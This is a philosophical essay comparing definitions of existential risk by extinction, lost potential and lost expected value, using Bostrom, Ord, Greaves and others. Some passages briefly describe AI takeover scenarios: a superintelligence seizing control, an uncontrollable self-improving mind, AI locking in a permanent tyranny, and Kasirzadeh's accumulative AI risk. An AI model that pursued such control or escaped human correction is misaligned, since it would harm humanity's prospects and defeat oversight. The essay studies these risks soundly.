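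A defender of the definition could reply that the takeover caused the extinction, because a free society might have learned to survive decades without harvests. The version that Cotton-Barratt and Ord criticise does refer to an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". But this reply works only if humanity dies out prematurely. If the regime stored enough food to survive the eruption and lasted as long as physics allows, the takeover would not cause premature extinction, even though the people living under the regime would have lost just as much.

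*Beyond Existential Risk* gives another example, in which a superintelligent AI takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive much as we conserve giant pandas. The human species might then last longer than it would have if it had stayed free. To include such cases, most philosophers in the field define existential catastrophe by lost potential or lost expected value instead of extinction.

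### Whether extinction would be bad

Some people doubt that extinction would be a great loss. Greaves observes that viewing it as a great loss follows naturally from totalism, the view that an outcome's goodness depends on the total well-being in all the lives ever lived. If the future would otherwise contain a trillion good lives, extinction removes all of them from the total.

On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Suppose everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and lived contentedly. Humanity would end in about a century, but on a simple person-affecting view it is hard to say who would be worse off, since the people who were never born do not exist. A nuclear war that killed everyone would still be terrible for its victims. But with eight billion people alive, the difference on this view between Parfit's war that kills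 99 percent of people and his war that kills 100 percent would mainly be another 80 million deaths. Person-affecting views vary, and Greaves says only that their implications for extinction are less clear than totalism's.

Other people give priority to reducing suffering. Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. If both count equally, its value is

100 − 10 = 90,

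and extinction would be a great loss. If each unit of suffering counts 20 times as much, its value is

100 − 20 × 10 = −100,

and extinction would be an improvement. In this example suffering has to count more than ten times as much as happiness before the verdict changes. The argument therefore depends both on a strong priority for suffering and on a forecast of how much there will be.

A third doubt concerns other animals. Greaves cites Todd May and David Benatar for the view that humans harm other species so much that our early extinction would be good on balance, even on a totalist view. Whether this is right depends on how people will treat animals over the whole future and how well animals would live without us. If people stopped farming animals, for example, the argument would be much weaker.

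One can also reject totalism and still think extinction would be a disaster. Parfit describes people who take this position because they admire the arts and sciences, and Greaves mentions a defence of it from the tradition of Thomas Aquinas that does not rely on adding up well-being.

These doubts matter even for broader definitions, because extinction often serves as their benchmark. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and counts anything about as bad or worse as an existential catastrophe. If extinction were only slightly bad, much smaller misfortunes would qualify. She accepts that people who reject her assumption need another benchmark. For those who reject it because humans harm animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent. Someone who thought extinction would be good on balance could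 then still count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

### When the narrow term is enough

People who disagree about how bad extinction would be can still investigate together whether a virus could kill everyone. *Democratising Risk* proposes studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of extinction for a similar reason.

Researchers have some evidence about extinction that they lack for permanent tyranny. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. It puts the chance of extinction from hazards unrelated to human activity at less than 1 in 870,000 per year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The review also mentions Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how these hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. The estimate also depends on who counts as humanity, because *Homo*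 includes extinct species such as the Neanderthals. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is much shorter, so it would give weaker grounds for confidence.

The narrow term also clarifies how much an argument has to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that because people live in many places and conditions, anyone who predicts extinction must explain why no group would survive and adapt. Evidence that AI could bring down financial systems or communications would not be enough. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a RAND scientist in Scientific American, likewise asks whether AI could kill every human.

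Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that the definitions often agree about whether something is an existential risk. For an asteroid that would kill everyone, the term "extinction risk" is enough. A writer who uses the term for artificial intelligence should also say who counts as humanity. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI replaces humans, and the successors are sentient in half of those cases, the chance that the human species ends this way is 10 percent, but the chance that all Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life does is 5 percent.

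## Definitions by lost potential

Greaves observes that most of the literature defines existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential, which can happen without extinction. She thinks Bostrom's definition is probably the most cited.

### The wordings of Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom published his first definition in 2002 and a revised one in 2013. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave a shorter one. For Bostrom, an existential risk threatens either extinction or a great loss of potential, while Ord mentions only potential. These are their exact words for each outcome:

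| Definition | Extinction | Loss of potential |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" |
| Bostrom, 2013 | "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" | "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" |
| Ord, 2020 | Not mentioned | "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" |

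In 2013 Bostrom added the word "premature", which excludes an end that comes only when humanity has lasted as long as physics allows. In 2002 he had excluded this case separately, saying it may be the best we can hope for.

The phrase "for desirable future development" was also new. It matters because humanity has the potential to do harm as well as good. If every country permanently gave up biological weapons, humanity would lose only abilities that no one should want it to have.

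The phrase also makes the definition depend openly on values, and Bostrom had already seen in 2002 that different values could greatly change what counts as an existential risk. Many people alive today would like to live to see a far more advanced civilisation, and one could argue that much of its value lies in their doing so. In that case, he wrote, even a smooth transition to such a civilisation eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. He made an exception for a breakthrough in extending life or the widespread freezing of bodies for later revival, and he left the broader question open.

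Ord does not mention extinction because, as Greaves explains, it would be superfluous, since humanity's potential is lost if humanity dies out. He also omits "permanent" and "drastic", though he intends both. For example, he sets aside "new dark ages", however terrible they would be, because they would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. Greaves therefore regards his definition and Bostrom's later one as essentially equivalent. Ord's is easier to remember, but it depends almost entirely on what "potential" means. According to a note in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he deliberately does not specify how the possible futures determine our potential.

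Bostrom's word "terminal" can mislead readers who take it in its everyday sense, to mean human extinction. Torres points out in an article for IEET that this reading would contradict the second half of the definition.

### Technological maturity and Bostrom's four classes

In 2002, Bostrom defined humanity's potential in terms of "posthumanity", a future condition in which people or their successors have far greater abilities than humans have now. He called sudden extinctions "bangs". In a "crunch", human life continues but never becomes posthuman. In a "shriek", humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

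In 2013 he replaced posthumanity with technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. Bostrom then sorted existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches this point and what happens if it does:

| Class (2013) | What happens | Example | Nearest class of 2002 |
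|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | The survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild industry | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich economy | Shriek |
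| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | A flourishing civilisation among the stars destroys itself in a war | Whimper |

Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity as the standard largely solved a problem with the older scheme. Bostrom's 2002 list of crunches included "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves so difficult that we never get there. But if humanity could never have succeeded, it is hard to see what it loses. Technological maturity depends on what is feasible, so if some hoped-for technologies turn out to be impossible, maturity is a lower level than people had imagined, and humanity can still reach it.

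Maturity measures only what a civilisation can do, so Bostrom needed the class of flawed realisation for civilisations that use great abilities badly. In one of his examples from 2002, a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself more and more intelligent until nobody can resist it. If it is selfish and stops others from doing the same, the whole future may reflect one person's wishes, even though the civilisation might be highly productive.

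Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes "plateauing", which can happen without a disaster. Progress levels off at perhaps somewhat more than today's level but far below maturity. Even if people were healthy, free and content, their civilisation would have suffered an existential catastrophe on his account. This is one reason why critics such as Cremer and Kemp in *Democratising Risk* consider this way of thinking techno-utopian and partisan.

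### Ord's three outcomes

Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future that gets locked in, and does not mention technological maturity. Extinction leaves a world without humans, an unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation intact but in a terrible form with little or no value.

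These three outcomes are easier to picture than Bostrom's classes, but a contented plateau does not fit them well. People on the plateau have not died out or lost their civilisation, so it would have to be a dystopia, and few readers would call it one. Yet Ord counts such cases as existential catastrophes. *Clarifying existential risks* quotes him as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, anything that locked in the current state would be one. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress.

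Ord defends this by comparing it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at once, but the decision may lock in a catastrophic outcome for the child's life. The comparison shows that a catastrophe need not cause suffering when it happens. It is less convincing as a guide to how bad the plateau would be, because the uneducated child grows up to be the person who has missed out, whereas much of what humanity would lose is the lives and achievements of people who will never exist. Readers who think of humanity as something like a single person with a life ahead of it will accept the comparison more readily than those who think only of individuals.

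### Three readings of "potential"

Bostrom and Ord both leave room for different views of what potential is. Greaves tests three ways of making it exact.

On the best-case reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. This matches one everyday use of the word. Greaves gives the example of someone who stays at home instead of going to a party and so never meets the person with whom they would have spent a happy life. That future was possible in the morning but perhaps no longer possible by midnight. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because an impossible future cannot later become possible. Any loss is therefore irreversible by definition, and the word "permanent" is unnecessary.

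However, it is doubtful that any catastrophe would make a good future strictly impossible. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. This possibility is too remote to plan around, but on the best-case reading it means that extinction would leave humanity's potential untouched.

Greaves gives a more realistic case that raises the same problem, a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship whose structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, and that humanity had an 80 percent chance of a free future before the takeover. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so on the best-case reading humanity has lost no potential, even though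 the expected value of its future has fallen from 80 to 1. People who worry about permanent tyranny have this kind of takeover in mind, and a small chance of escape should not stop it from counting as an existential catastrophe.

One could defend the best-case reading by counting only "live" possibilities. Greaves replies that live possibilities must differ from remote ones in how probable they are, which leads back towards expected value. A cut-off would also give strange results. If only futures with a probability of at least 2 percent were live, a regime with a 1 percent chance of falling would have destroyed all of humanity's potential, and one with a 3 percent chance would have destroyed none of it.

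Ord cannot intend the best-case reading, at least not strictly, because he says that the destruction of potential includes cases "where there remains some remote chance of recovery". Greaves's dictatorship is such a case.

The expected-value reading defines potential as the probability-weighted value of the future. This gives the right answer about the dictatorship but fits ordinary language less well. A teacher who says that a lazy student has great potential means that the student could do well by working harder, not that good marks are likely.

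Greaves's third reading, which Ord also considers, comes closer to what the teachers mean. This best-conduct reading defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. An asteroid that kills everyone destroys this potential, because nobody is left to act. So does a collapse after which the survivors could not rebuild however hard they tried.

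The best-conduct reading fails for tyranny because it implies that a locked-in dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential at all. If all of humanity followed the best course of action, the dictator would resign and the guards would open the prisons, so assuming ideal conduct means assuming that the tyranny ends. But a locked-in dictatorship is so bad because we do not expect people, least of all the dictator, to behave as they should.

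A defender could reply that only the regime's subjects should be assumed to act well, and that their potential is lost if they still could not overthrow it. This helps with a tyranny imposed by force, but not with what Ord calls a "desired dystopia", such as a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion because its people want to. Everyone there is both a subject and a supporter, so the system would end if its subjects acted as well as possible. The original reading also makes the loss of potential depend too much on who enforces the rules. Potential would be lost under a tyranny enforced by machines that no human could stop, but not if human guards enforced the same rules.

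The table shows whether potential falls drastically on each reading, ignoring possibilities as remote as quantum fluctuations:

| Case | Best-case reading | Expected-value reading | Best-conduct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and nobody could rebuild it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of falling | No | Yes | No |
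| People remain free but will almost certainly waste the future | No | Yes | No |

The last case is the hardest for the expected-value reading. Aird's *Clarifying existential risks* distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a scenario in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. For example, a safe and free civilisation might spend nearly all its wealth on contests over who is richest, with a 99 percent chance of never doing anything better. On the expected-value reading, becoming such a civilisation is an existential catastrophe, but many people would say that the civilisation still has its potential and is wasting it.

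But this civilisation and the dictatorship have the same chance of a good future, 1 percent. People stay in the dictatorship because of force and in the contests out of habit. That difference may affect whom we blame, and perhaps how we would try to help, but it doesn't affect how much good the future is likely to contain. Greaves concludes that definitions by potential are acceptable, and that on the best understanding of "potential" they are equivalent to definitions by expected value. She does not claim to have a conclusive argument for this. The case of the wasted future is the main reason someone might still want to distinguish the two kinds of definition.

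### How much must be lost

All three definitions require a very large loss, but none gives an exact threshold. Ord leaves his vague on purpose. He explains that an existential catastrophe destroys "the greater part of our potential" and leaves hardly any of it. These two conditions differ slightly, because losing 60 percent of humanity's potential would destroy the greater part of it but still leave a good deal.

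Aird worries about the opposite misunderstanding, that readers will take "destruction" to mean total destruction. He would change Ord's definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. A commenter on his post thought the extra words were not worth adding to such a short and successful definition.

"The vast majority" is still vague, but Aird doubts that this matters much. He does not expect estimates of existential risk to change a lot if the threshold moves from losing 75 percent of our potential to losing 99 percent. Whether he is right depends on how likely losses between those thresholds are. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing more than 99 percent of our potential, and a 1 percent chance of losing between 75 and 99 percent. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 75 percent then raises the estimate from 10 percent to 11, which hardly matters given how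 uncertain such estimates are. If the chance of a loss in between were 8 percent, the estimate would rise from 10 percent to 18.

The threshold makes no difference for extinction, since everything is lost. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the dictator of a permanently stable world could in principle produce a society anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on the dictator's goals. Aird's reply is therefore reliable for asteroids and engineered viruses but much less so for political lock-in, where partial losses are a serious possibility.

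Some permanent losses are far too small a share of the future's value to count as drastic by any plausible standard. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce its value by 5 percent at every later time. If the future would otherwise have contained the value of a trillion good lives, the loss would equal 50 billion of them, several times the number of people now alive. The paper questions why people who care about the long-term future should attend only to drastic losses.

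That is a good question about priorities, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong to include "drastic". Aird calls these cases "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. Including "drastic" is harmful only if people forget this.

### Permanent and unrecoverable losses

Any great loss is permanent in the sense that it can't be undone. For example, nothing can bring back the happiness that people missed during the Second World War. Greaves distinguishes this from a stricter sense, in which a loss is permanent only if the prospects from each later date onwards are also much worse than they would have been. The loss from the war was not permanent in this stricter sense, because people born in 1960 still had most of humanity's future ahead of them. A definition of existential catastrophe needs the stricter sense, because otherwise every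 tragedy would count as permanent.

Nobody can be certain when a loss happens that it is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show why this is a problem for Bostrom's definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime from which there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something we should try to avoid for the same reasons as an existential catastrophe. If it is one, and people later escape and recover, the loss of potential was not permanent.

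The solution with the fewest drawbacks is to read "permanent" as "very probably permanent", judged at the time of the takeover. People who escaped would then say that they had survived an existential catastrophe. This sounds odd, but it is no worse than saying that a patient recovered from a fatal dose of poison, meaning a dose from which almost nobody recovers.

Arepo argues, more radically, that the idea of an unrecoverable state is superfluous because such states are really premature extinctions that take a long time. He cites Ord's remark that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity is then much more likely to collapse or go extinct than to fulfil its potential. He adds Bostrom's suggestion that survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. In both cases people never leave the Earth, so they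 die out much sooner than if they had settled other worlds. Arepo concludes that most of the lost value comes from this early end, not from the poorer lives people lead in the meantime.

The timescales support him. Ord writes that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that humanity could have trillions of years if it learned to reach further into the cosmos. Suppose that a tyranny confines people to the Earth for 500 million years, and that they would otherwise have lasted for a trillion. The period of the tyranny makes up

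500 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

of the time they could have had. If every year is worth the same, 99.95 percent of the value lies after the regime's end, and humanity would lose all of that even if life under the regime were perfect.

The argument does not work for a tyranny that spreads through space and lasts as long as the universe can support life. Such a regime would not shorten humanity's existence, so all of its harm would come from how people live under it. Arepo accepts this exception but takes Ord's remark that dystopias must end as a sign that Ord finds such a regime implausible. He also says that if it is plausible, calling it an "existential" catastrophe is odd, since it has nothing to do with whether humanity exists.

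Neither reply removes the exception. A remark by Ord cannot settle whether a regime could last that long, because that depends on technology and politics. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced artificial intelligence might make particular values and institutions effectively permanent, and a regime with that technology could probably also travel through space. Arepo's second reply concerns only the label, and a tyranny lasting trillions of years would be among the worst outcomes anyone has described, whatever people called it.

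His reduction also relies on a particular way of counting value. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live, and little about how many there are or for how long, will not agree that 500 million years of oppression are a minor part of the loss. They would consider the tyranny the disaster and might even welcome the early extinction.

Arepo is more convincing when he says that recovery is a matter of degree. He finds it hard to imagine a real collapse or tyranny so hopeless that someone who maximises expected value would give up on a great future. He also thinks that even setbacks as small as the 2008 financial crisis may slightly raise the risk of premature extinction. His later essay, Arepo (2025), *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, develops the point about resources. Each civilisation uses up whatever is easiest to obtain, so the next one starts with less, and the chance of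 eventual flourishing may fall dramatically after a catastrophe that people survive.

Suppose this chance is 50 percent today, but would be 30 percent after one global collapse and 10 percent after a second. Humanity could recover from either collapse, yet the two together would remove four fifths of its chance. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the effect could be smaller if the survivors had good records of lost technology, which would make rebuilding easier. The size of each drop is therefore uncertain, but in an example like this, giving the three probabilities is more informative than asking whether either collapse was permanent.

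### Whether a slow loss counts

People who write about existential risk usually have sudden events in mind, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. Ord uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", not for a series of events that are bad only when added together. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes this passage as typical of how people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system that pursues a harmful goal and cannot be stopped. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event triggers a collapse from which it does not recover.

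She explains the second hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance in one part, such as an error in an automated trading system, spreads to the parts that depend on it. It may grow as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty results or the effects feed back to where they began. Past a critical threshold, another small shock can suddenly change the state of the whole system.

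Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Societies might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave the world so fragile that a modest shock could set off failures in its economic, political and military systems at once.

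The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It helps show how civilisation could collapse without a superintelligent machine. But fragility alone does not explain why a collapse would last. Explaining that requires a further reason, such as the exhausted resources that worry Arepo.

Accumulative risk fits the definitions by lost potential better than the contrast with Ord suggests. Kasirzadeh uses a definition close to his, and her two hypotheses are about how a catastrophe comes about. A decisive event also need not be abrupt. Ord allows that climate change could be an existential catastrophe even if its worst effects came centuries later, because our actions now might make them almost inevitable. In his view, the catastrophe would happen at the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing.

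Looking for a single event can still mislead. Suppose that the chance of a good future falls from 90 percent to 30 percent over forty years as institutions weaken, and that a cyberattack then reduces it to zero. The attack accounts for only 30 of the 90 percentage points lost, though it is the obvious candidate for the catastrophe. The same problem arises with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's supervolcano, which kills the last subjects of a tyranny thousands of years old. In both cases, most of the damage came before the event an observer would notice.

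Some losses might have no decisive moment at all. Bostrom's main example of a whimper is a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spend some of their resources on things we value, such as play, grow more slowly than those that spend everything on growth. Unless someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, or deliberately favours the slower kind, competition could eventually eliminate whatever made that civilisation worth having. Bostrom thinks that near-term choices may determine whether we start down such a track. If so, there is a decisive moment after all, but it may not be so neat. Suppose that each decade removes 2 percent of the remaining potential. After a thousand years,

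0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so 87 percent of the potential has gone, although no single decade was drastic.

One could deal with this by asking whether humanity's prospects have become drastically worse between two dates, instead of looking for an event. Greaves considers a definition of this kind. The comparison has to allow for value that people have already enjoyed. Near the end of a very long and happy history, humanity would have little left to look forward to, but only because it had fulfilled its potential. Ord does not regard extinction at that point as a catastrophe.

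The word "event" is harder to apply to something that never happens. If humanity could settle other planets but never does, there may be no date at which it failed. Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation includes this case, because it describes a whole history in which humanity never reaches maturity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to speak of events. If life could have arisen on a planet but didn't, they think it is clearer to call this a missed opportunity than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. This seems right for humanity too, unless some decision or change makes the failure very hard to reverse. A treaty that banned space travel for ever would do that, but a century of indifference might not.

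The date assigned to a slow loss also affects estimates of its probability. When Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, he includes disasters that pass the point of no return in that time, even if their effects come later. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that damage from artificial intelligence becomes irreversible this century, and that civilisation would collapse before the century ends in only a fifth of those cases. The risk this century would be 5 percent by Ord's method, but 1 percent if only cases where civilisation had already collapsed were counted.

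## Definitions by lost expected value

One can also define existential risk by how much value an event removes from the future, rather than by what humanity could still achieve. That amount depends on whether one counts the value the future actually loses or the value it could have been expected to contain.

### Losses of actual value

The simplest version, which counts actual value, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future would otherwise have had. Greaves, who considers this definition, takes that value to be whatever would disappear if humanity died out immediately but painlessly. This includes the good and harm that people do to animals, but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet, since those would continue without us.

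Small actions can have enormous effects that nobody could foresee, which is a problem for this definition. Greaves imagines helping somebody cross a road. The delay might, for instance, change when that person conceives a child, and therefore which child they have. A century later, a descendant of this child sets up a permanent worldwide tyranny that would not otherwise have arisen. Helping the person across the road caused the loss of most of the future's value, so on this definition it was an existential catastrophe.

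Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but she doubts that it would lead anyone to act badly. Beforehand, refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a tyranny by some equally unpredictable route, so nobody had a reason to spend money to prevent the help. Still, it seems more natural to say that a harmless act led to a catastrophe than to call the act itself a catastrophe.

One could get this result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, but the tyranny is not part of crossing the road. Greaves rejects this rule because the harm from existential catastrophes is typically spread mostly across the whole future. The rule would also exclude the clearest existential catastrophes. If an asteroid killed eight billion people and prevented a trillion good lives, the people killed would make up less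 than 1 percent of the lives lost.

A better definition would require that the harm follow reasonably predictably, or that it would still have followed if the circumstances had been slightly different. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone whether it arrived a minute earlier or later, but a tyranny that resulted from someone crossing a road at a particular moment might have been prevented if that person had paused at the kerb for a few seconds. However, predictability depends on the probabilities beforehand, so a definition with this requirement is already close to an ex ante one. Greaves suggests that using expected value from the start may be more natural.

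### The expected-value formula

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". People who reject expected value as a guide to decisions can substitute another ex ante measure. A risk-averse person, for instance, might give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Greaves says that her discussion doesn't depend on which measure is used.

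She specifies that the expected value must be that of humanity's future, and she turns the definition into a formula. Let E(now) be the expected value as things stand, E(C) the expected value if event C happens, and E(X) the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)].

The left side is the expected value lost through the event, and the square brackets contain the expected value that would be lost through extinction. To meet the definition, the first loss must be more than a fraction α of the second. The examples below set α at 50 percent.

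The comparison with extinction matters because some value does not depend on humanity. Suppose a tyranny lowers the expected value of our future from 80 to 1, while aliens in a distant galaxy enjoy lives worth 1,000 whatever happens here. The expected value of the whole universe then falls from 1,080 to 1,001, a loss of only 7 percent. In Greaves's formula, the aliens add 1,000 to E(X) as well, so the loss is still 79 out of a possible 80. For the same reason, it does not matter where one puts zero on the scale of value.

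### How the formula treats a dictatorship

The dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape illustrates the formula. Before the takeover, humanity has an 80 percent chance of a free future, worth 100. Extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0, so the takeover lowers the expected value from 80 to 1. Humanity loses 79 of the 80 points it would have lost through extinction, or almost 99 percent. The takeover is clearly an existential catastrophe, even though people may still escape.

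Some years later the regime finds and closes the last way out. The expected value falls from 1 to 0, so humanity loses all the expected value it had left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is a second existential catastrophe.

The result changes if life under the regime is slightly better than extinction. With a regime worth 2, the expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

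The takeover still eliminates about 96 percent of the value at stake. But when escape becomes impossible, the expected value falls only from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

In both versions, humanity loses about one point when the way out closes. This loss counts as an existential catastrophe in only one version because the formula measures each loss relative to the value that remains at the time. When almost none remains, a tiny difference in how good the regime is can determine whether the loss counts.

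Existential catastrophes can therefore differ greatly in size, and some can be smaller than losses that do not qualify. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that makes the future 5 percent worse. If that had happened to the original future, humanity would have lost 4 of its 80 points. That is four times the loss when the regime makes escape impossible, but still far too small to qualify. Comparisons between losses at different times should use points, not percentages. The percentage is still useful to the regime's subjects, because it measures how much of what they have left is at risk.

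The formula breaks down if the regime is worse than extinction. With a regime worth −2, the expected value after the takeover is 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, so immediate extinction would be a slight improvement. The right side of the formula is then 0.5 × (−0.98 − 0), or −0.49. An event that changes nothing loses 0 expected value, which is greater than −0.49, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's definition rests explicitly on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. That assumption can fail if the world becomes bad enough, even for people who accept it today.

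### Small chances and narrow escapes

Expected value can also depend heavily on an unlikely outcome. A participant in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report worried about an event that removes a small chance of something hugely valuable. For example, humanity might have a 1 percent chance of a future worth a million and a 99 percent chance of one worth 100. The expected value is

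0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099.

If an event removes the 1 percent chance and leaves humanity with a certain future worth 100, 99 percent of the expected value is lost. But humanity was very likely to have that future anyway, so the participant was not sure that the event was a catastrophe.

The reply in the discussion was that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind. We may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but much of our expected value comes from that chance. This fairly describes what the definition implies, but it will not persuade anyone who distrusts expected-value calculations. Someone who would not give up a secure good life for a 1 percent chance of a far better one may not consider losing that chance a disaster either. They could replace expected value with a measure that gives less weight to very unlikely outcomes.

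Another difficulty is that an ex ante definition can count a narrow escape as an existential catastrophe even if it ruined nothing in the long run. One participant in the discussion suggested the eruption of the supervolcano Toba as a past existential catastrophe, saying that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. If the eruption did bring a 60 percent chance of extinction, it removed about 60 percent of humanity's expected value and was an existential catastrophe under this definition. But humanity recovered and now numbers more than eight billion.

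Some dangerous episodes would not count as existential catastrophes under this kind of definition. Greaves quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a war had a 50 percent chance of destroying all of humanity's prospects, the crisis reduced expected value by 17 to 25 percent. It created a large existential risk, but it was not an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 percent loss.

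### Whose probabilities

A definition by lost expected value must specify which probabilities to use. If it uses people's actual degrees of belief, it can wrongly count an event as an existential catastrophe because someone became more pessimistic for a bad reason. Greaves gives the example of a person who becomes far more pessimistic about humanity after a bad day, or even after feeling a tingle in a little finger.

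She prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked this out. If a detective has all the clues that point to the butler but still suspects the cook, the evidential probability that the butler did it is high. Because people have different evidence and gain more over time, whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging and when.

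Using evidential probabilities helps with a problem that Joe Carlsmith raises in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on my own degrees of belief, then when I forecast that an event would be one, I am forecasting my own beliefs. I would be saying, for example, that I am 50 percent confident that I am more than 90 percent confident of something. Carlsmith would rather fix a standard, such as what I would believe after thinking about the question for six months. Evidential probabilities provide such a standard, though people may find it hard to tell what their evidence supports.

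These definitions also depend on what it means for an event to "bring about" a fall in expected value. If the probabilities are evidential, it can't simply mean that they are lower after the event than before it, because then even extinction would not qualify. If everyone dies, nobody is left with any evidence, so nobody's probabilities fall.

Greaves's main test is a case she calls Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this, so the rest of humanity might go on hoping forever.

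Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happens when the regime takes power, whether or not anyone finds out that it is permanent. If people did find out, their expectations would collapse, but the disaster would already have happened. *Clarifying existential risks* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes an unnoticed disaster of this general kind, in which AI gradually sends the world off course without "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" what has happened.

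### Why conditioning makes a discovery count as a catastrophe

One can take the current probabilities and suppose that the event happens, rather than comparing probabilities before and after it. The standard way to do this is conditioning, which means setting aside every possibility in which the event does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 100 percent.

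Conditioning on an event can change the probability of another event that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next will also land heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

In Secret lock-in, say that people's evidence makes it 30 percent likely that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 0. Otherwise they will overthrow it, and the future is worth 100. They may also find documents that seem to prove that it is permanent. Such documents are nearly always genuine, but there is a very small chance that they are misleading. The table shows how the probabilities change when one supposes that people find the documents:

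| Possibility | As things stand | Conditioning on the discovery | Imaging on the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and people find documents | 9.9% | 99% | 30% |
| Permanent, and people find nothing | 20.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Not permanent, but people find misleading documents | 0.1% | 1% | 70% |
| Not permanent, and people find nothing | 69.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value of the future | 70 | 1 | 70 |

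Conditioning on the discovery lowers the expected value from 70 to 1, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Any sufficiently bad news can have the same effect. Carlsmith mentions learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought, which would reduce what we can hope for without making anything worse.

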